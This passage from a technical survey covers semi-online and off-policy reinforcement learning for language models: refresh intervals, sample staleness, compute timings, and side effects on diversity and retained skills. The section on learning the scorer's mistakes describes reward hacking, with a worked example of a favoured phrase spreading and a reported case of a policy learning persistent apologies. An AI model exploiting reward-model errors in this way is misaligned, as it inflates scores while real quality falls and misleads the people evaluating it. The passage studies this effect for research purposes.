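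For language-model rollouts, a threshold is hard to choose. In Pan's runs, the KL divergence between the two policies grew roughly exponentially within a cycle and reset at each refresh. In the uncorrected-temperature runs at an interval of 192, it passed 1 nat (the natural-log unit of information) per token 9 to 19 updates before accuracy fell. But in some runs with lower sampling temperatures, it passed that level only after accuracy fell, and one run collapsed without reaching it. Song and colleagues tracked how closely successive gradients pointed in the same direction. Near the boundary, this measure looked normal for most of the run and rose only shortly before the collapse.

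A drop in the effective sample size may be an earlier sign of collapse. Huang and colleagues found that it fell before the KL divergence jumped and the reward dropped, in both math and arithmetic-puzzle training. Their method, VCPO, therefore takes smaller update steps instead of shortening the interval.

### Discounting old samples

Training can also keep its refresh schedule and give old rollouts less influence. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, store rollouts for reuse and draw the most informative ones more often. They multiply each rollout's priority by

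$$e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

where $\Delta$ is its age in updates and $\tau$ sets how fast the priority fades. With $\tau = 100$, a rollout loses half its priority every 69 updates.

The exponential form comes from the effective sample size, which for $n$ rollouts is at most $n\,e^{-D_{\text{KL}}}$, where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence between the current and behavior policies. If the divergence grows by a constant amount per update, this bound shrinks exponentially with the rollouts' age. The amount depends on the learning rate, so a good value of $\tau$ does too. Ma and colleagues tune $\tau$ by hand. Their method beat on-policy training by 46% on a search task, while the same replay without the age discount made results worse.

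Discarding rollouts based on age alone can be a mistake. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, studied systems that generate and train at the same time, so the model may be updated several times while it writes a long response. Rejecting the oldest responses would therefore remove many of the long ones, which often belong to hard problems. Their method, PACE, separates the updates that happen while the model is writing a response from those that happen while the finished response waits in a queue. It counts updates during the wait in full, but discounts those during writing if the newer policy still assigns similar probabilities to the tokens already written.

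PACE also adjusts the share of responses it rejects. If 1,250 responses are waiting and the target is 1,000, it aims to reject a fifth, smoothing this share over time. On six math benchmarks, average accuracy was 18.7% higher than with unfiltered training of the same duration.

He et al. use the importance ratios to set the discount. Their analysis starts from the exact correction, which uses one ratio for each whole response, so the bias comes from limiting large ratios. Their method, GMC-GRPO, reduces that bias by capping the average ratio of a group instead of each ratio separately. Suppose four responses have ratios of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 4.5, and the cap is 1.2. The average is 1.5, so the method multiplies all four ratios by 0.8. This preserves the responses' relative influence, whereas clipping each one separately could remove the last one's contribution entirely.

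## What does refreshing less often save?

Refreshing the generator less often makes training riskier because the samples are older. The savings that can justify this risk usually come from generating responses in larger batches, switching between generation and training less often, and running the two at the same time. The model usually has to write just as many responses. In the Llama chat runs, every update uses new responses to 32 prompts, so 1,500 updates need 48,000 sets of responses, whether the program refreshes the generator 1,499 times or 149. That number falls only if the policy trains on the same responses more than once.

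### Where the time goes

| Cost | Where it comes from | Effect of a longer interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | the model writes responses token by token | same number of responses, but in larger batches |
| Scoring | a program, a reward model or a person judges each response | little change for programs, fewer rounds for people |
| Gradient updates | the trainer computes the loss and changes the weights | none |
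| Copying weights | the program sends the new weights to the generator | fewer copies |
| Idle processors | GPUs wait for the longest response or for the other stage | less waiting |
| Memory | the training and generation software each hold a copy of the model | one of them can be unloaded during a long stage |

Generating responses is often the slowest part of training. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the training system of the Chinese company Meituan, reports that generation takes 50% to 80% of each step. Extra GPUs let a system write more responses at once, but they don't finish a long response much sooner, because each token depends on the ones before it. Lu and colleagues point out that the longest response can be more than 20 times as long as the median. In synchronous training, the other GPUs wait for it to finish.

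Scoring can take almost no time. When Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school math with online DPO, checking the answers took 0.1 seconds of a 25.5-second step. Using a reward model adds a pass through another network, and human judgments can take days.

The compute needed for gradient updates depends on the loss. In the same math experiments, both RLOO and online DPO sampled four solutions per problem, but DPO trained only on the best and the worst. The run took 218 minutes with DPO and 385 with RLOO, and DPO saved this time without using any old samples.

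Generating responses during training takes extra memory because training and generation run best on different software. A standard training library took about 60 seconds on four GPUs to generate a batch of 1,024 math solutions, while vLLM, a library built for generation, took 11.5 seconds on one. A system that uses both on the same GPUs has to fit both in memory. Training with Adam typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model. If the training data structures stay in memory during generation, there is less room for partly written responses, so the GPUs can work on fewer at once.

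### A formula for the time per update

Let $g$ be the time it takes to generate and score the responses for one update, $u$ the time for the update itself, and $c$ the time for a refresh, including the switch between the two kinds of software. The average time per update is then roughly

$$t_{\text{synchronous}} = g + u + c$$

$$t_{\text{staged}} = g_s + u + \frac{c}{s}$$

$$t_{\text{overlapped}} = \max(g,u) + \frac{\min(g,u) + c}{s}$$

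A synchronous run generates, trains and refreshes for every update. A staged run generates the responses for $s$ updates at once, then trains on them. Its generation time per update, $g_s$, is usually shorter than $g$, because large batches keep the GPUs busy.

An overlapped run uses separate GPUs for generation and training. After each refresh, the trainer waits for the first batch of responses. It then trains on one batch while the generator generates the next, so the slower stage determines the time per batch. At the end of the interval, the generator waits for the trainer to finish. Each stage has only some of the GPUs, so $g$ and $u$ are both longer than they would be on the full set.

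If the policy uses each response for $E$ updates, the generation time per update is divided by $E$.

### Four long stages instead of a thousand short ones

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* gives the most detailed timings for a staged run. It compares standard GRPO, which refreshed every 4 updates, with μ-GRPO, which refreshed every 1,024, on five models. Each run used four H200 GPUs and generated about a million responses over 4,096 updates. The table gives total hours, with generation hours in parentheses. The last column shows how many times faster standard GRPO would be if generation took no time.

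| Model | Standard GRPO | μ-GRPO | Speedup | Speedup with free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.7 (15.1) | 18.6 (12.7) | 1.22 | 2.99 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.7 (8.8) | 18.1 (4.7) | 1.31 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 20.5 (11.2) | 12.4 (5.2) | 1.65 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.2 (21.3) | 25.9 (7.9) | 2.25 | 1.58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.9 (26.0) | 51.3 (21.4) | 1.21 | 1.72 |

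For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, generation took 8.8 of the 23.7 hours. The other 14.9 hours would remain even if generation took no time, so faster generation alone could make the run at most 1.6 times as fast. The μ-GRPO run took 18.1 hours, which is 1.3 times as fast. Most of the 5.6 hours saved came from generation, where the time for 1,024 responses fell from about 31 seconds to 17. The other 1.5 hours saved came from the rest of the run, which works out to about 5 seconds for each of the 1,020 refreshes avoided.

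The speedup for Qwen3-8B is well above what eliminating generation time alone could achieve. Time outside generation also fell, from 36.9 hours to 18.0, although the number of updates and responses was the same. If the refreshes explained this, each would have taken more than a minute. A more likely explanation is that the μ-GRPO model wrote shorter responses, which take less time to generate and to train on. This model also lost about 2 points of accuracy, so some of the reasoning it left out may have been useful.

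M2PO, which also refreshed every 1,024 updates, supports this reading. It kept Qwen3-8B's accuracy within 0.2 points of standard GRPO, but the run took 49.7 hours and generated responses more slowly than standard GRPO. Over all five models, M2PO took 184 hours and standard GRPO took 187, so refreshing 256 times less often saved almost no time in those runs. M2PO's models may have written longer responses, or its runs may have used a less efficient setup. The paper describes the staged pipeline in detail only for μ-GRPO and plain GRPO.

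The paper reports an average speedup of 1.53, or 1.35 without Qwen3-8B. But the baseline already refreshed only every 4 updates, so the saving compared with fully online training could be larger.

The paper also reports a 2.2-times speedup on DeepSeek-7B, but this counts only the time μ-GRPO needed to reach standard GRPO's accuracy. The full run was only 1.2 times as fast, taking 51.3 hours instead of 61.9. μ-GRPO ended 2.5 points ahead on this model, so it passed standard GRPO's score well before the end. A developer gets the larger saving only by stopping at a target accuracy instead of training for a fixed number of updates.

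The strongest evidence for long stages comes from programming. The full training run for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B took 45.7 hours instead of 98.9, a 2.2-fold speedup, and accuracy stayed within a point of standard GRPO's.

### Generating and training at the same time

Lanchantin and colleagues argue that semi-online DPO is efficient because the generator doesn't change within an interval, so it can answer all of the interval's prompts in parallel while training continues. They expect the benefit to grow with $s$ and to matter most for large models, where generation takes the most compute. But they report no timings, so we can't tell how much time semi-online training saved in their experiments.

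Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on chat prompts with online DPO, using one GPU for generation and seven for training. In their synchronous run, each update took 21 seconds of generation and 33 seconds of training. The next table gives estimates from applying the formula to these times, ignoring the time refreshes take.

| Schedule | Seconds per update | Speedup | Average staleness |
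|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 1$ | 54 | 1 | 0 |
| $s = 2$ | 43.5 | 1.24 | 0.5 |
| $s = 5$ | 37.2 | 1.45 | 2 |
| $s = 10$ | 35.1 | 1.54 | 4.5 |
| $s = 100$ | 33.2 | 1.63 | 49.5 |
| Constant lag of one update | 33 | 1.64 | 1 |

If refreshes take no time, refreshing every $s$ updates gives $1 - 1/s$ of the possible time saving. That is 90% at $s = 10$, and raising $s$ to 100 makes training only 6% faster while making the samples eleven times as stale. These figures hold only if the number of updates stays the same. If $s = 10$ requires a lower learning rate, and the run then needs 54% more updates, the time saving disappears.

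The last row describes a different schedule, in which the generator writes the next batch while the trainer works on the current one. The program copies the weights after every update, so each response is exactly one update old. This schedule is slightly faster than refreshing every 10 updates ($s = 10$), and its samples are fresher. But it copies the weights more often, so in this example it is no longer faster once a refresh takes more than about 2.3 seconds.

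Noukhovitch and colleagues used this one-update lag in 2024, when preference training for language models was almost always synchronous. Their measured times show how much of the theoretical saving they achieved in practice.

| Training with online DPO | Synchronous, measured | Overlapped, ideal | Overlapped, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 54 seconds | 33 seconds | 39 seconds |
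| Rho 1B, grade-school math | 25.5 seconds | 12.9 seconds | 15.1 seconds |

Both runs lost some time because the two stages interfered with each other. Noukhovitch and colleagues blame Python, which lets only one thread execute at a time, and the transfer of weights and responses between the stages. They suggest refreshing less often as one way to reduce the transfer delay.

Overlapping generation with training made the math run 1.7 times as fast as the synchronous version, taking 129 minutes instead of 218. Generation and training took almost equally long in that run, which is when overlap helps most, because it can nearly double the speed. For the chat run, the paper gives totals of 230 and 142 minutes in one table and 213 and 154 in another. The times per update agree with the second set, so the speedup was probably about 1.4 times rather than 1.6. With PPO, which spends much longer on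 training, overlap shortened the chat run only from 507 minutes to 446. In all these comparisons, the final scores were practically the same with and without overlap.

For summaries, the overlapped run with a 2.8-billion-parameter model was about 25% faster than the synchronous run. This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of overlap, because the synchronous run generated its responses with the slower training library.

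Overlapping generation and training leaves one stage idle if the other takes longer. In the summarization experiments with the largest model, the generation GPU was idle half the time. Noukhovitch and colleagues used that time to generate four responses per prompt instead of two, and trained on the best and the worst. The larger difference in quality let them halve the number of updates, and training reached the same win rate 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous run. But the policy drifted further from its starting point.

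An overlapped version of μ-GRPO, which permits a much larger lag, finished training sooner than GRPO. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with two GPUs for each stage, GRPO with a lag of at most 4 updates took 22.3 hours, and the trainer spent 24.2% of its time waiting for responses. μ-GRPO with a lag of up to 1,024 updates took 17.4 hours, and the trainer spent 0.6% of its time waiting. The reduction in waiting is enough to explain the whole saving.

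Both overlapped runs copied the weights every 4 updates, so the larger lag saved time without reducing the number of refreshes. The larger lag helped because finished responses could wait in a queue, which kept the trainer supplied when generation temporarily slowed. The staged μ-GRPO run on the same number of GPUs took 18.1 hours, so overlap made little further difference.

### Large systems allow a lag of a few updates

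Developers of large models have adopted overlapped training, but mostly with much smaller lags than the intervals in the DPO and μ-GRPO experiments. Meta described its system in *LlamaRL* (2025), and Alibaba and Meituan have measured theirs.

| System | Model | Permitted lag | Highest reported speedup | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LlamaRL* | Llama, 405B | one or more updates | 10.7 | older synchronous systems such as DeepSpeed-Chat |
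| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 2 updates | 2.24 | simple synchronous training |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 1 and 3 updates tested | 2.12 | synchronous training in the same software |

The 10.7x speedup includes the effects of changes other than using old samples. Meta's system also moved generation to separate GPUs, where it could run at lower numerical precision, and copied weights much faster. The other two baselines are more similar to the new systems, and the speedups over them are close to 2x.

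Lu and colleagues explain why a small lag can be enough. Suppose each step uses $N$ responses on $K$ GPUs. An average response takes $\bar g$ seconds to write and $\bar u$ seconds to train on, and the longest takes $L$ seconds to write. If the developer divides the GPUs between the two stages in the best way, a permitted lag of $\alpha$ updates gives

$$T_{\text{synchronous}} \le \frac{N}{K}(\bar g + \bar u) + L$$

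$$T_{\text{overlapped}} \le \frac{N}{K}(\bar g + \bar u) + \frac{L}{\alpha + 1}$$

The first term is the work itself, which overlap can't reduce. The second is the wait for the longest response, which a lag spreads over several steps. If the work and the longest response each take 60 seconds, the limit falls from 120 seconds with no lag to 90 with a lag of 1, 80 with a lag of 2, and 67 with a lag of 8, so small lags give most of the benefit.

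Measurements support this, although the steps are different. With 24 GPUs for training and 16 for generation, a lag of 1 raised throughput by 28% and a lag of 2 by 64%, and larger lags added nothing. With a worse split, 32 for training and 8 for generation, throughput rose by at most 25%. In nearly every setup Lu and colleagues tried, the lag needed for full speed was 1 or 2, whatever the size of the model. It rose to 4 only when each step used very few responses, because one long response then holds up a larger share of the work.

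Developers can reduce some of this waiting without training on old samples. Lu and colleagues also spread the responses to each prompt across different GPUs, instead of generating them all on one. In their largest test, this cut generation time from 149 seconds to 81. A comparison with a simple synchronous system therefore overstates how much of the speedup comes from staleness.

Overlap also helps on tasks where the model acts in an environment, because the environment's response times vary. Lu and colleagues report speedups of 2.72x on ALFWorld, a simulated household, and 1.81x on software engineering.

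Hu and colleagues deal with long responses by keeping several versions of the policy in use. The version that began a response also finishes it, while new prompts go to the latest version. On 64 GPUs, the generation-only part of each step fell from 14.9 minutes to 1.8, which the paper's abstract reports as generation becoming 8.2 times as fast. The whole step became only 1.56 times as fast, which implies that the rest of it grew from about 8 minutes to 13, probably because training had fewer GPUs. Headline figures for faster generation generally overstate the speedup of the whole step.

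The system has also trained a model of about 500 billion parameters on 4,096 processors. Hu and colleagues report that whole runs in this setup were two to four times as fast as with a well-tuned synchronous system, with no loss of quality. In a 100-step test with the 32-billion-parameter model, though, the model learned somewhat more slowly with a permitted lag of 3 than with a lag of 1, so extra steps used up some of the time saved per step.

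Long intervals can save a lot of time when copying weights is slow, but better engineering has made copying much faster. *LlamaRL* cites 111 seconds for one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model in OpenRLHF, an earlier system, and estimates more than 900 seconds for 405 billion parameters. At 111 seconds, copying after each of 1,500 updates would take 46 hours, and copying after every 10 updates instead would save nearly 42 of them. Meta's system copies the weights directly between GPUs in about 2 seconds. At that speed, the same 1,500 copies take about 50 minutes, and an interval of 10 would save about 45 minutes.

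The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage that overlaps generation with training and sends new weights to the generator after every update. The synchronization interval is therefore $s = 1$, but the training is still off-policy because the samples are one update old. A later stage, in which a teacher model scores the current model's responses, stays synchronous.

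The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a 250-billion-parameter model with an age limit for each token, since the model can be updated several times while it writes one long response. The trainer ignores tokens older than the limit, and drops the whole response only if too few of its tokens are fresh enough. Suppose the limit is 4 updates and at least half the tokens must be fresh. If the model wrote the first 3,000 tokens of a 10,000-token response 6 updates ago and the rest within the last 4, the trainer uses the last 7,000 tokens, whereas discarding the response would waste all the computation that went into it.

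Overlap also causes a problem at the start of a run. Short responses finish first, so the first updates would use mostly short responses, and the policy could learn a false link between length and reward. The Solar developers therefore generate several batches before the first update and then choose responses of all lengths for each batch.

These large systems train mainly with policy-gradient losses, and none of the reports tests long intervals with DPO. The reports suggest that a lag of one to three updates provides most of the available speedup when a program or reward model does the scoring and the weights can be copied quickly. Intervals of 100 or 1,000 updates make more sense when generation and training share GPUs, or when copying is slow.

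### Human labels

Refreshing less often saves the most time when people judge the responses. Each round of labeling has a fixed delay, because the developer has to send out the responses, wait for the labelers and check their work. If a run has $F$ rounds with a delay of $d$ each, and $n$ labels that take $\ell$ each, labeling takes

$$T_{\text{labels}} = F d + n \ell$$

Fewer rounds reduce only the first term. If each round has a delay of one day, a run that collects new labels for each of its 600 updates would have 600 days of delay, while a run with two rounds would have two. At the weekly pace that Anthropic and Meta used for their early chat models, 600 rounds would take more than eleven years. The number of labels would be the same however many rounds there were, and so would most of the payment to labelers.

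A reward model avoids the wait for human labels, so developers can refresh the samples much more often than the labels. Developers who need human labels in each round can use the waiting time to train more on the responses they already have. Noukhovitch and colleagues simulated this by making two or three updates on each batch instead of one. Policies with 410 million and 1 billion parameters reached higher win rates from the same number of responses, but they drifted further from the starting model.

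The alternative is to run a few more rounds. The single extra round that helped in *BPO* needed no additional labels, so its main drawback was one more delay.

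## Does semi-online training share the side effects of online training?

Semi-online DPO comes close to online DPO on benchmarks, but models with similar scores can behave differently. Training can make a model's answers more alike, teach it to exploit the reward model's errors, or erode skills that the training doesn't cover. Scores on the trained task may not reveal these side effects.

### Loss of variety

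A common measure of variety is the *entropy* of the model's choice of next token:

$$H = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$. With only two possible tokens, the entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%.

Lanchantin and colleagues averaged this quantity over all the tokens in their rollouts. In math training, it fell sharply in every run except the offline one, while the average length of the answers stayed stable. Semi-online DPO therefore shares this side effect with online DPO and GRPO. In the offline run, the starting model wrote all the rollouts, so the trained policy's own answers could have become much more uniform without affecting the measurement. The offline result therefore doesn't show that fixed data prevents the problem.

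Entropy fell less in chat training than in math training, even when both kept the reference model fixed, so reference updates don't explain the difference. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that chat training preserves more variety because its rewards are on a scale and the model improves gradually.

They also tried to prevent the fall by adding an entropy bonus to the semi-online DPO objective for math. They tested four coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.0005 and more than one synchronization interval, but found it hard to keep entropy stable throughout training. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in training reasoning models, where the effect of the bonus depended heavily on its coefficient and on the training data. The Skywork developers did stabilize entropy by adjusting the coefficient during training or by raising the upper clipping limit,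 and test scores improved. DPO has no clipping limit, but an adjustable coefficient might work for it too.

It is unclear whether longer intervals help or hurt. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes online training as more prone to this collapse because the model learns from its own answers, so its training data becomes less varied as they do. Semi-online training has the same feedback loop, but the model generates new training data less often, which might slow the collapse. In the Skywork experiments, however, more updates per batch of rollouts made entropy fall faster and generally lowered test scores, in line with what *BAPO* found for GRPO. Both results come from policy-gradient losses with clipping, so they may not apply to DPO.

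Entropy also measures only part of what people mean by variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured diversity after each stage of training and found that the range of meanings shrank even when the range of wording stayed the same or grew. The timing depended on the model's training history. Models trained to reason step by step lost most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, so DPO had little left to remove. Ordinary instruction-following models lost more during DPO. The semi-online experiments started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through several rounds of post-training, so a less heavily trained model might have lost more variety.

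### Learning the scorer's mistakes

A reward model only approximates human judgment, and fresh samples help a policy find the reward model's errors. Suppose the reward model overrates any response that contains a certain phrase, so that such a response always outscores those without it. The policy generates eight responses per prompt, and the program pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

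| Share of the policy's responses with the phrase | Share of prompts where the chosen response has it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 30% | 94% |

At first, the phrase appears in 1% of responses but 8% of chosen ones, so training makes it more common. In offline training, the share among chosen responses stays at 8% because the data never change. With refreshes, the updated policy generates the next batch, so the phrase appears in more responses, is chosen more often, and becomes more common still. A longer interval between refreshes delays this process but doesn't stop it.

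*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy began to apologize persistently, and training collapsed.

In the Llama chat runs, Lanchantin and colleagues found that answers generally grew longer over time in both online and semi-online training, which they attribute to the reward model's preference for long answers. In one of their math runs, which used no reward model, answers instead collapsed to very short lengths. To limit the growth in the chat runs, they normalized the rewards for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep. This helps select a good model from a run, but it doesn't change what the policy learns during the run. They mention two remedies that would, a reward model with less length bias and a length penalty in the loss, but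 chose checkpoint selection because it was simpler.

AlpacaEval also corrects for length, so longer answers alone are unlikely to explain the large gains on chat. But such corrections address only known biases. If the reward model and the judge share some other preference, the policy would score higher on the benchmark by exploiting it.

In *over-optimization*, the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses stalls or falls. Measuring it requires a more reliable judge that isn't used directly to train the policy. The summarization experiments of Noukhovitch and colleagues come closest to measuring it at several refresh intervals. Training on old samples slowed PPO but didn't change its tradeoff between quality and drift, so the old samples only delayed over-optimization. A semi-online run can therefore look safer than an online run after the same number of updates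 because its policy has drifted less.

With online DPO, a short interval of 4 updates gave a slightly higher win rate and less drift than fully online training. With a larger reward model, the policy reached the same win rate while staying closer to its starting point. No one appears to have published a similar test of semi-online DPO on chat with a model as large as the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

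### Loss of other skills

Lanchantin and colleagues also tested whether online DPO on one task affected performance on the other. The table shows accuracy on the two math benchmarks and GPT-4o-judged scores on the two chat benchmarks.

| Online DPO training | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Math only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
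| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Math, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Chat, then math | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat alone cut accuracy on Math500 by 12.4 points, or about a quarter. Training on math first did not prevent the loss, as the chat stage still brought accuracy below its starting level. When chat came first, the math stage restored the model's math skills and also raised its chat scores. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the chat scores rose because the chat benchmarks include some math and coding questions. The two-stage runs also used far more prompts than the chat-only run, which may account for some of their higher chat scores.

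Mixing both kinds of prompt in each batch avoided the loss. The model scored nearly as well on math as the math-only model and slightly better on chat than the chat-only model. But adding other data doesn't always prevent forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026) compared training on legal data with training on a large general dataset and found no consistent advantage for the general data, which slightly increased forgetting in math and reasoning.

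All the trained models in the table are fully online. Lanchantin and colleagues give no cross-task scores for their offline or semi-online models, so we can't tell whether refreshing the samples less often would have made the loss larger or smaller. The best evidence on this comes from studies of other losses.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on one task and measured how much their accuracy fell on others. When Llama 3.1 8B learned to answer general-knowledge questions by imitating a larger model's answers, it gained 11.1 points on that task and lost an average of 38.5 on the others. With GRPO, it gained 14.6 and lost nothing. Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model usually made little difference, and a policy-gradient method without GRPO's advantage estimate also caused little forgetting. Chen and colleagues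 concluded that GRPO caused less forgetting mainly because it uses on-policy samples.

They then tested how fresh the samples had to be, using supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. When all the answers came from the starting model, forgetting was severe. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing, and its accuracy on the new task matched or exceeded that of the model that imitated a larger one. This was true of Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Iterative DPO uses the same schedule, which suggests that generating new answers only occasionally can protect other skills. But the loss used no rejected responses, and lowering the probability of those could have other effects.

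Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that forgetting depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. A model that trains on its own samples shifts probability among answers it already gives, so it tends to reach a solution close to where it started. Training on answers from another source can move it much further. In their language-model experiments, the KL divergence explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting, though Chen and colleagues report that the relationship didn't always hold in their setting.

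Shenfeld and colleagues also tested SimPO, an offline preference loss related to DPO, on science questions with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning, so contrasting good and bad answers isn't enough to prevent forgetting. But the incorrect answers came from another model, while semi-online DPO uses answers from a recent copy of the policy. Shenfeld and colleagues say they did not study training that is online but off-policy, which is the semi-online case.

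If distance from the starting model does drive forgetting, the settings that make semi-online DPO work may make forgetting worse, because a small $\beta$ and a moving reference both let the policy move further from that model. This may partly explain why online chat training with $\beta = 0.01$ made the model worse at math even though every sample was on-policy. The reward model may also have favored a style of answer that is bad for solving problems.

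Keeping those skills doesn't always require on-policy data, either. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated the Llama 3.1 8B experiment on general-knowledge questions. With a different learning rate and batch size, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but it fell short on the new task even with more passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues generally recommend combining a lower learning rate with smaller batches, which allow more updates per pass.

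Joshi and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools. Giving up 1 point of accuracy on the new task preserved 9 points on the model's other skills. But an on-policy method, in which the model learned from its own answers, worked well over a wider range of learning rates than supervised fine-tuning. It gained 26.7 points on bar-exam questions and lost 5.4 on other skills, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Training on fresh samples may therefore leave more room for error in choosing the settings. Joshi and colleagues say that DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards still need this kind of test.

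### Testing the model between refreshes

The time between refreshes could make these side effects easier to control. A new version of the policy generates training data only after the program copies it into the generator, so a developer could test it first. If the policy had become repetitive or lost a skill, the developer could return to an earlier checkpoint before the new version's answers entered the next batch.

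No study has measured whether such tests make semi-online DPO safer, so this argument is untested. A developer can also pause a fully online run at any update, so the advantage is mainly convenience. When generation and training overlap, stopping for tests loses some of the time the overlap saves.

The tests need not take much compute. Joshi and colleagues used nine categories of benchmarks to choose training settings that preserved a model's skills. Using only three of them, which covered general knowledge, math and the refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choices on every task. They also tried to detect forgetting from the training loss and the size of the weight changes, which would take less compute, but neither distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others.

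Researchers have measured the effects of correcting the reward, though only between much longer rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO for four rounds of 6,000 steps in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Before each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model compared new responses from the latest policy, in place of human labelers, and a small reward model learned from those comparisons. In the first round, quality collapsed once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the small reward model agreed much more closely with the large one. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

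The best results came from training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each time. Semi-online training instead continues with the same policy, an approach that worked badly in these experiments. A policy that had learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover under a better one, which Wolf and colleagues attribute partly to its loss of entropy. With an interval of 10 or 100 updates, a correction could come much earlier, perhaps while the policy could still recover, but no one has tested this. The correction would also require new human judgments or a better scorer. The Llama chat runs refreshed only the samples, so any errors in the reward model remained throughout training.
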